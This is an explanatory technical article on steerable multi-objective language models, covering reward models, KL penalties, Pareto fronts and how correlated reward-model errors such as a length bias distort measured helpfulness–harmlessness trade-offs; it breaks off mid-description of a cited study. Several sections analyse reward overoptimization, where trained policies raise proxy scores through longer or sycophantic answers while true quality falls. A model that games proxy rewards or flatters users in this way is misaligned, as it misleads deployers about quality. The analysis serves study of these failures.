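# How flawed reward models distort the trade-offs of steerable language models

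## What a steerable language model is and how its trade-offs are measured

A steerable language model is one whose behaviour a deployer can adjust after training by setting weights on several objectives. The objectives are qualities people want in a response, most often helpfulness (the response does what the user asked) and harmlessness (it does not help anyone do damage). A company running a medical information service may want a different balance from one running a homework tutor for children, and both can use the same steerable model at different settings.

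Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, present one such model, LambdaMix, and show its answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses and offers ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explains how sellers exploit scarcity and warns against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it describes price anchoring, still with an ethical caveat. Two learned scoring models rated the three answers. Helpfulness rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, while harmlessness fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8, even though its weight had dropped to zero. This is a single prompt, and averaged over the 1,354 test prompts, the harmlessness score never fell when its weight went up. Still, the scores alone don't show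 whether the third answer is actually safer than the second or was only rated safer.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

The scores come from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, judging a single objective at a time if the data are for a steerable model. Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, so that its numbers agree with the picks. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score:

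$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The fitting procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice, averaged over all comparisons. If the annotator picked the response that was two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator picked the other one, the loss is about 2.13, and fitting moves the two scores closer together.

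The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The formula also doesn't include annotators' reasons for their picks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it treats a pick as the outcome of a hidden reward plus random noise. If annotators tended to pick answers that sounded confident, the fitted score will rise with how confident an answer sounds, whatever objective the score is supposed to measure.

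The second stage trains the language model on these scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the model as it stood before reward training the reference policy. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

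The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference: it takes each response the new policy gives, compares the probabilities the two policies assign to it, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives:

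$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response scores two points above another and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^4$, or about 55. If $\beta$ is 2, the factor is 2.7. Lambert wants the penalty because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". A policy with too much freedom to maximize that signal ends in overoptimization, where a higher score no longer brings a better response.

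### Adding up several objectives

For several objectives, the usual recipe fits a separate reward model to each and combines their scores. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) gives the standard version, with non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

The combined score $r_w$ then replaces $r$ in the penalised objective. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, a response that scores 3 and 1 respectively gets a combined score of 2.6.

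The obvious way to offer several balances is to train a separate policy for each weighting, but this takes a lot of computation. Karouzos and Aletras count 160,000 generated responses to train five fixed settings, against 32,000 for one model that accepts any setting. Steerable methods avoid training a policy for each weighting in different ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts the weights into the prompt as plain text ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), while *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the parameters of separately trained models.

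An objective with a weight of one half can have more or less than half the influence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an objective on which nearly all annotators agree gets wide gaps between scores, and one on which they split gets narrow gaps, so the first can dominate the second at equal weights. LambdaMix deals with this by standardising each reward across the eight responses it samples for a prompt before it applies the weights. As its designers acknowledge, training then does not necessarily optimise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. A weight of 0.5 therefore specifies different trade-offs in systems that scale their rewards differently.

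### The Pareto front and its hypervolume

To compare settings, researchers run each policy on a set of test prompts and average its scores on each objective separately. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*). The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A deployer moving along it can gain on one objective only by losing on another.

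Take four invented policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Policy that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | none |
| B | 5 | 7 | none |
| C | 4 | 5 | B |
| D | 8 | 3 | none |

B scores higher than C on both objectives, so anyone who trusts these scores has no reason to deploy C. The other three models, A, B and D, form the Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on $w$, the weight on helpfulness. A has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and D when it is higher.

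C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Lee and colleagues explain that when all the weights are positive, a policy that matches another on every objective and beats it on one has the higher sum. But a policy that no other dominates may still not have the highest sum under any weighting. Suppose B scored 5 and 5.5. Neither A nor D would dominate it, but its equal-weight sum would be 5.25, against 5.5 for each of them, and no other weighting would put it first either. Lu and colleagues object to fixed weighted sums because they miss any part of a front that bends inward. A deployer could fill such a gap by sending half the traffic to A and half to D, which would give averages of 5 and 6 but make behaviour inconsistent.

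A single number for the whole front is useful when two steering methods compete. The common choice is the hypervolume, which for two objectives is just an area. Pick a reference point that is no better than any of the policies on either objective, here (0, 0), draw a rectangle from it to each policy, and measure the region that the rectangles cover together. From 0 to 2 on the helpfulness axis the tallest rectangle is A's, with height 9; from 2 to 5 it is B's, with height 7; from 5 to 8 only D's remains, with height 3. The hypervolume is

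$$2\times 9 + 3\times 7 + 3\times 3 = 48$$

C adds nothing to the total area because its rectangle lies inside B's. The total also depends on the reference point. If that point moves to (2, 3), the rectangles of A and D shrink to lines and the total is just B's 3 × 4 = 12, as if the two extreme policies were worthless.

Published hypervolumes depend on such choices. Karouzos and Aletras rescale their average helpfulness and harmlessness scores so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1, then measure the hypervolume from (0, 0). On the model Qwen3.5-9B, they get 0.8735 for LambdaMix and 0.7760 for the strongest competing method, which takes the weights from the prompt. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results.

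### The proxy front and the true front

Every quantity so far takes the scores as given. A deployer cares about the true reward, which is how good a response really is on an objective, but nobody observes it directly, so reward models supply a proxy reward instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines a reward error as a case in which the true and proxy rewards differ on some prompt and response, and classifies these errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on training. A wrong score therefore does not always harm the policy, but it can still make the policy look better or worse on a chart than it is.

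The proxy front is the Pareto front computed from the reward models' scores, and the true front is the one computed from the true rewards. In the four-policy example, the harmlessness model might give D a 3 when its true harmlessness is 7.5, because D answers many innocent questions that sound dangerous. If the other scores are right, D dominates both B and C under the true rewards, so the true front consists of A and D. On the proxy front, moving from A to D gains six points of helpfulness and loses six of harmlessness, but the true loss is only 1.5. A deployer who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally and relies on the proxy scores would choose B over D, although B's true weighted sum is 6 and D's is 7.75.

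Rame and colleagues also write that the true front is unknown in practice, but for a different reason. Better data or a better training algorithm might produce policies that no one has trained yet, so any front holds only relative to a training procedure. A measured curve can both leave out possible policies and put the ones it includes in the wrong place. To study the second problem, experimenters often use a stronger, held-out reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of the true reward.

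The helpfulness and harmlessness curves for LambdaMix are proxy fronts, because learned reward and cost models supply both scores. Another test of LambdaMix uses no learned judge. It adds two constraints, such as a word limit or a required format, to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and programs check the answers and the constraints. On the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness increased accuracy from 0.470 to 0.953 and reduced compliance with the constraints from 0.978 to 0.745. None of the eleven settings dominated another.

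Part of this apparent trade-off is surely real, because a limit of 40 words on the whole response leaves little room for the step-by-step working that the model's instructions also demand. Another part comes from the scoring rule. The accuracy check counts an answer only if it is inside a particular pair of tags, and one of the constraints requires the entire response to be a single object in JSON, a data format. A response can satisfy both by placing the tags inside the JSON text. One that gives the right number in JSON without the tags gets full marks for format and zero for mathematics, even though correctness and format do not conflict there. The average scores do not separate these cases from those with word limits.

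The curves for helpfulness and harmlessness have the same ambiguity, and their scoring is much less transparent. Some of the slope may come from value conflicts, such as a request for working instructions to make a nerve agent, where no available response fully serves both objectives even if the judge is faultless. The rest would come from measurement conflicts, where the reward models' scores conflict although the objectives do not. If a user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, a complete answer is helpful and hurts no one, but a harmlessness model that reacts to the word "kill" may still score it below a refusal.

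Preference data do not come sorted into these two kinds. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use a typical working definition, under which two objectives conflict on a pair of responses when their labels favour different responses. This definition identifies a disagreement but not its cause. A reward model's name also may not fully describe what the model measures. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained for harmlessness beat those trained for helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalise responses that look useful but are imprecise. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, assume that helpfulness, harmlessness and humour trade off against one another. A downward curve between two reward scores is consistent with that assumption,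 but it is equally consistent with faulty scoring.

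## How an error in one reward model reaches every weighting

Suppose a helpfulness model adds half a point to a response's score for each extra paragraph, even if the paragraph is useless. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, it still contributes a tenth of a point per extra paragraph to the combined score, and this bonus disappears only when the weight is zero. Its effect at other weights also depends on whether the harmlessness model rewards, penalises or ignores extra paragraphs.

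To follow such errors along the weights, write each proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r_i = r_i + e_i$. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, the combined score is

$$\hat r_w = \underbrace{w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2}_{\text{true weighted reward}} + \underbrace{w\,e_1 + (1-w)\,e_2}_{\text{combined error } e_w}$$

The reward models' errors mix in the same proportions as the objectives. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, because training depends only on differences between scores. The harm depends on how much the error varies between responses.

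### Error variance along the weights

The usual measure of that variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, taken here over the responses the reference policy gives to a prompt. Let both errors have variance $s^2$ and correlation $c$. The correlation is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The rule for the variance of a sum gives

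$$\mathrm{Var}(e_w) = s^2\big[w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2c\,w(1-w)\big] = s^2\big[1 - 2(1-c)\,w(1-w)\big]$$

The product $w(1-w)$ is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at equal weights. The variance is therefore $s^2$ at the ends for any correlation, and $s^2(1+c)/2$ in the middle. With $s^2 = 1$:

| Correlation of the errors | $w = 1$ | $w = 3/4$ | $w = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
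| 0 (independent) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| −1 (opposed) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Independent errors in the two reward models partly average out when the rewards are mixed, so the combined error is largest when one model has all the weight. Shared errors don't average out, so if both models add the same bonus for length, every weighting includes the full bonus. Equal and opposite errors cancel when the two models have equal weight.

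The minimum moves if one reward model is noisier than the other. With independent errors of variance 4 and 1, the combined error is smallest when the noisier model has a weight of 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 or more, no mixture has a smaller error than the better model alone.

A smaller error in the middle is less of an advantage than it looks, because the true weighted reward usually varies less there too. Let the true rewards have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and let the errors be unrelated to them. The ratio of error to signal is then

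$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_w)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_w)} = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1-2(1-c)\,w(1-w)}{1-2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)}$$

At equal weights, this ratio is $(1+c)/(1+\rho)$ times its value when all the weight is on one objective. If the errors are independent of each other and so are the objectives, the ratio is the same at every weighting, and mixing doesn't make the combined score more reliable. Equal weights give the worst ratio when the errors are more strongly correlated than the objectives ($c > \rho$), and the best ratio when they are less correlated.

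### From the combined score to the policy

Putting the combined score into the formula for the best penalised policy gives

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\hat r_w(x,y)/\beta}$$

Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the reference policy. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows why no other policy does as well. For any policy $q$, the average score minus the KL penalty equals

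$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi_w$ is the unique maximum.

Because the weights sum to one, the tilt also factors into one term per objective. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one specialist policy per objective and multiply their probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight. If every specialist is optimal for its own reward, the product over whole responses is exactly $\pi_w$. A specialist's errors are raised to the same power as the rest of its policy. Suppose the first reward model has weight $w$ and overrates a response by two points, and $\beta$ is 1. The error multiplies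 the odds of that response against a correctly scored one by $e^{2w}$, which is 7.4 at full weight, 2.7 at one half and 1.2 at one tenth.

The same algebra gives the cost of the error. Suppose engineers train on the proxy rewards, but someone then judges the policy by the true weighted reward minus the same KL penalty. By an identity in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the policy falls short of the best possible result by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the policy that the true rewards would have produced. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that the variance of the error determines the divergence between two such policies. In general, this variance has to be taken under policies that lie between the two. When scores follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the variance under the reference policy is enough, and the shortfall is

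$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_w)}{2\beta}$$

The loss is therefore proportional to the error variance in the table above. With independent errors, a policy trained at equal weights loses half as much as one trained with all the weight on either reward. A higher $\beta$ reduces the loss at every weighting, but it also reduces what the policy can gain from the correct part of the score.

### How far each quantity moves

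A loss in the weighted total doesn't say which objective has suffered, or whether responses have become longer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact formula for the change in any bounded property $g$ of a response. In the notation used here it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{\,\hat r_w/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,\hat r_w/\beta}\big]}$$

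The covariance is again over the reference policy's responses, and it is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Training makes a property more common exactly when the property tends to rise with the exponentiated score among those responses. This can happen even if nobody put the property into a reward. When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the change in the property is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(g, \hat r_w)/\beta$.

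For Gaussian scores, that approximation becomes exact. Suppose that $g$ and the combined score are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them has a bell-shaped distribution too. Let the combined score have variance $V$. Multiplying its bell curve by $e^{\hat r_w/\beta}$ produces another bell curve with the same variance and a mean that is higher by $V/\beta$. The property $g$ splits into a part proportional to the combined score, with coefficient $\mathrm{Cov}(g,\hat r_w)/V$, and a remainder independent of it. Training leaves the remainder alone, so the mean of $g$ moves by the coefficient times $V/\beta$. Averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio in the same way gives the KL divergence:

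$$\Delta g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, \hat r_w)}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_w)}{2\beta^2}$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Gaussian tilt to study what happens when engineers remove a single bias from a reward model. The tilt works equally well for two reward models and a range of weights.

### A length error with opposite signs

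Call the first objective helpfulness and the second harmlessness, with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $L$ be the length of a response. All three are Gaussian and independent under the reference policy, each with mean zero and variance 1. The helpfulness model overrates long responses and the harmlessness model underrates them by the same amount:

$$\hat r_1 = r_1 + L, \qquad \hat r_2 = r_2 - L$$

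Length is a natural choice, since Lamparth and colleagues describe its correlation with learned rewards as a recurring problem. The opposite signs are an assumption. One can imagine annotators who read a long answer as thorough when they judge helpfulness and as risky when they judge harmlessness. The combined score is

$$\hat r_w = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2 + (2w-1)\,L$$

Its variance is $w^2 + (1-w)^2 + (2w-1)^2$, or $2 - 6w + 6w^2$. To compare settings that have moved equally far from the reference policy, choose $\beta$ separately for each weighting so that the KL divergence is always 1. That requires $\beta = \sqrt{1 - 3w + 3w^2}$, and the shift formula then gives every gain over the reference policy:

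| Weight on helpfulness | Proxy gains (helpfulness, harmlessness) | True gains (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 1.94, −0.55 | 1.11, 0.28 | +0.83 |
| 2/3 | 1.73, 0 | 1.155, 0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1.73 | 0.58, 1.155 | −0.58 |
| 0 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 | −1 |

At equal weights the length terms cancel, and the true gains equal the proxy gains. Moving all the weight to helpfulness leaves true helpfulness unchanged and lowers true harmlessness from 1 to 0. But the helpfulness score rises from 1 to 2 and the harmlessness score falls from 1 to −1, so the conflict between the objectives looks severe. The harmlessness score is below the reference policy's level only because the responses are longer; true harmlessness is at that level.

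True helpfulness doesn't even rise steadily with its own weight. It equals

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{1 - 3w + 3w^2}}$$

which peaks at 1.155 when $w = 2/3$ and then falls to 1. Between these two settings the coefficient on true helpfulness grows by half, from 2/3 to 1, while the coefficient on length triples, from 1/3 to 1. To keep the KL divergence at 1, $\beta$ must rise by a factor of 1.73, and this more than offsets the extra weight on helpfulness. The helpfulness proxy keeps rising all the way, because it counts the added length as helpfulness.

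True harmlessness falls over the same range, so the setting at 2/3 dominates every setting above it under the true rewards. By symmetry, the setting at 1/3 dominates every setting below it. Only the middle third of the range belongs to the true front. On the proxy front, no setting dominates any other, so a deployer who looks at the chart sees a full range of reasonable choices, even though the third at each end overshoots.

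For independent quantities with unit variance, the KL divergence from the reference policy equals half the sum of the squared shifts. At full weight on helpfulness, that is $\tfrac12(1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2)$, and half of it comes from a change in length. Length's share falls to one sixth when helpfulness has a weight of 2/3, and to zero at equal weights. With the same divergence as at full weight, a perfect reward model for helpfulness would have raised helpfulness by $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, instead of 1.

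### Fixed penalty or fixed distance

Many training runs use a single value of $\beta$ for every weighting, so the KL divergence varies with the weights. With $\beta = 1$ in the example, the divergence is 1 at either end and 0.25 at equal weights. It is lower in the middle because the combined score varies less there, as the two unrelated objectives partly average out and the length terms cancel. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a constant at fixed $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. A combined score with half the spread therefore trains the policy as though the penalty had doubled.

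The choice changes the shape of the curve. At $\beta = 1$ the true gains are $(w, 1-w)$, which run in a straight line from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). True helpfulness now rises with its weight throughout, and no setting dominates another. The proxy gains, $(3w-1,\, 2-3w)$, also lie on a straight line. The balanced policy looks mediocre because it has moved only a quarter as far in KL as the policies at the ends. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would reach a KL divergence of 1 and gain one point on each objective. Someone who compares the settings at a single $\beta$ can mistake the effect of this weaker training for a loss caused by balancing the objectives.

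Engineers can remove the difference by dividing the combined score by its own standard deviation, the square root of its variance. The Gaussian formula then gives a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$ at every weighting. If they instead standardise each reward before combining them, the divergence can still vary. Both proxies in the example have variance 2, so standardising them separately halves the variance of the combined score at every weighting, and the model still moves four times as far at the ends of the weighting range as in the middle.

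Comparing models at equal KL divergence is fair only if they were optimized with the same method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach similar rewards. They also warn that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

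### Why unrelated objectives compete for a KL budget

Even perfect reward models produce a trade-off when the KL divergence is fixed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a single Gaussian reward can rise. If the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ among the reference policy's responses and the policy may move by at most $K$ in KL divergence, then for any positive number $t$ the gain is at most

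$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For a reward with unit variance and a budget of 1, a policy can gain at most 1.41.

The argument covers a single reward, but any weighted sum of two Gaussian rewards is itself a Gaussian reward, so the limit applies to every such sum. For two independent objectives with unit variance, these limits together amount to

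$$(\Delta r_1)^2 + (\Delta r_2)^2 \le 2K$$

With $K = 1$, the possible gains lie inside a quarter circle of radius 1.41. A policy can gain 1.41 on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness, or 1 on each, but not 1.41 on both. The front slopes downward even though the objectives are unrelated and both reward models are perfect.

The slope arises because few responses are good in two unrelated ways. About 16% of the reference policy's responses are more than one standard deviation above average in helpfulness, and the same share is that far above average in harmlessness. Only about 2.5% are both. A policy that gives only the responses above the helpfulness threshold, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of 1.84 from the reference policy. Requiring responses to pass the harmlessness threshold as well doubles the divergence to 3.68.

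The two objectives do not conflict here, since some responses serve both and the reference policy sometimes gives them. If the budget doubles to 2, the balanced policy gains 1.41 on each objective, as much as either could gain alone with a budget of 1. If the objectives did conflict, a larger budget would not help in the same way, because no response would fully satisfy both. A downward slope at a fixed KL divergence can therefore come from the budget alone, even without errors in the reward models.

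### A shared error that hides a conflict

Errors can also make objectives look more compatible than they are. Let the true rewards now have covariance −0.5, so that more helpful responses tend to be less harmless, and let both reward models overrate length:

$$\hat r_1 = r_1 + L, \qquad \hat r_2 = r_2 + L$$

Length is still independent of both true rewards. The shared term adds 1 to the covariance of the two scores and changes it from −0.5 to +0.5. Anyone who checks the reward models against each other on ordinary responses will find that they tend to rise together. The combined score contains the whole of $L$ at every weighting, and at a KL divergence of 1 the gains are:

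| Weight on helpfulness | Proxy gains (helpfulness, harmlessness) | True gains (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 1.58, 1.58 | 0.32, 0.32 | +1.26 |
| 0 | 0.5, 2 | −0.5, 1 | +1 |

The proxy scores show every setting improving on the reference policy in both helpfulness and harmlessness, with training for helpfulness alone making the model somewhat more harmless. This training actually makes the model less harmless than it was before. A deployer who required only that neither quality get worse would accept both extreme settings based on the scores, even though each setting makes at least one quality worse.

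The scores now overstate the true rewards most at equal weights, where the errors cancelled in the earlier example. The scores rise by 1.58 on each objective there, and the true rewards by 0.32, about a fifth as much. Four fifths of the KL divergence goes into length at equal weights, compared with half at the ends, because the ratio of error to signal is higher. The errors are perfectly correlated and the objectives have a correlation of −0.5, so the ratio at equal weights is $(1+1)/(1-0.5)$, four times its value at the ends. The length error is no larger at equal weights, but the two conflicting objectives partly cancel in the combined score, so length accounts for most of what remains.

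The reward models in the two examples have the same amount of error. Each score has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so each model, tested separately on its own objective, would do equally well in both examples. A deployer therefore cannot use the accuracy of individual reward models to determine which weightings to distrust, because that depends on how the errors of different models vary together.

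### What the Gaussian model leaves out

Lamparth and colleagues write that their Gaussian constructions are "not intended as empirical models of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The two examples here are not meant as empirical models either. Both treat every prompt alike, although a length bonus may matter a great deal for an essay question and hardly at all for a request to translate one word. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum at each weighting, while the algorithms in use only approximate it.

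Real scores can also have rare, extreme values, which the bell curve makes almost impossible. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high scores can reverse whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference policy corrects it half the time and agrees with it half the time. The first reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives 95% of the agreeing responses a 0 and the other 5%, which are especially charming, a 6. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, so this reward model seems to favour corrections.

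Suppose the second reward model gives all these responses the same score and $\beta$ is 1. At a weight of 0.2 on the first model, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to about 48%. At full weight, training raises the share to 89%, because it multiplies the probability of each charming response by $e^6$, or about 400, before normalisation. The covariance formula for Gaussian scores would predict a fall in both cases, to 46.5% and 32.5%. A test at a low weight can therefore show the share falling even though a higher weight would raise it.

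In the Gaussian model, the relation between scores and true rewards also stays the same however far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest version, with one reward and independent noise, in which the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain. That share equals the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. For the helpfulness model in the examples, it is one half, which matches the true gain of 1 and the proxy gain of 2 at full weight. The true reward can therefore grow more slowly than the proxy reward but can never fall while the proxy rises. In their experiments, however, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as training against the proxy continued. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores tracked quality less well.

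The drop in true helpfulness above a weight of 2/3 has a different cause. It appears when the weight changes while the KL divergence stays fixed. At any nonzero weight in that example, lowering $\beta$ would keep raising true helpfulness without limit, so the example has no point at which training should stop.

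## Overoptimization at different weightings

Training against a real reward model should stop at some point, and Gao and colleagues measured where that point lies for a single reward. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

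### The gold reward curve for one objective

Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall of the gold score with a formula for each optimization method, using the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and setting the initial policy's gold score to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting each curve to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The curve for reinforcement learning (RL) peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

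Between the peak and the return to zero, the policy still performs better than the one training started from, but worse than an earlier version of itself. The proxy score keeps rising, so engineers who watch only that score cannot tell that they have passed the peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after sampling up to 1,000 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6. The formula still predicted the gold score well when they sampled up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The RL formula is less reliable very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

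Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the RL runs, $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant. Policy size mattered much less, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the location of the peak depends mainly on the reward, it should also move when a deployer changes the weights, because each weighting gives the policy a different reward to maximise.

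In these experiments, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also note that a gold reward model cannot reproduce the errors of human annotators, who may pick a response that only appears to be what they want.

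### How the peak grows with preference data

Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the highest attainable gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

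Their argument treats optimization as picking the best item from a collection. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy can make an informed choice among about $2pM$ of them. The best of $N$ Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Together with the limit on what a KL budget $K$ allows, this gives

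$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

Tests of the law used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n sampling. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no clear difference between them. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better than $\log M$ in the tests for the two larger proxies. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3% for the two smaller proxies.

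Either form implies slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4 and roughly doubles $\log M$, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL budget.

The law matters for a steerable model when one objective has more data than another. Suppose engineers have 100,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 10,000 for harmlessness. If every response in the data is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), $\log(pM)$ is 11.5 for helpfulness and 9.2 for harmlessness, so the two ends of the weighting range can use similar budgets. If only one response in a thousand is relevant, the values are 4.6 and 2.3, so the helpfulness end can use twice the budget. However, Aouad and colleagues tested a single objective, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training a policy.

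### Two rewards in one training run

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization with several rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was the METEOR score, which measures how closely the words and phrasing match the line a person wrote. The other was an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier puts the generated and human lines in the same category, such as "question", and 0 otherwise.

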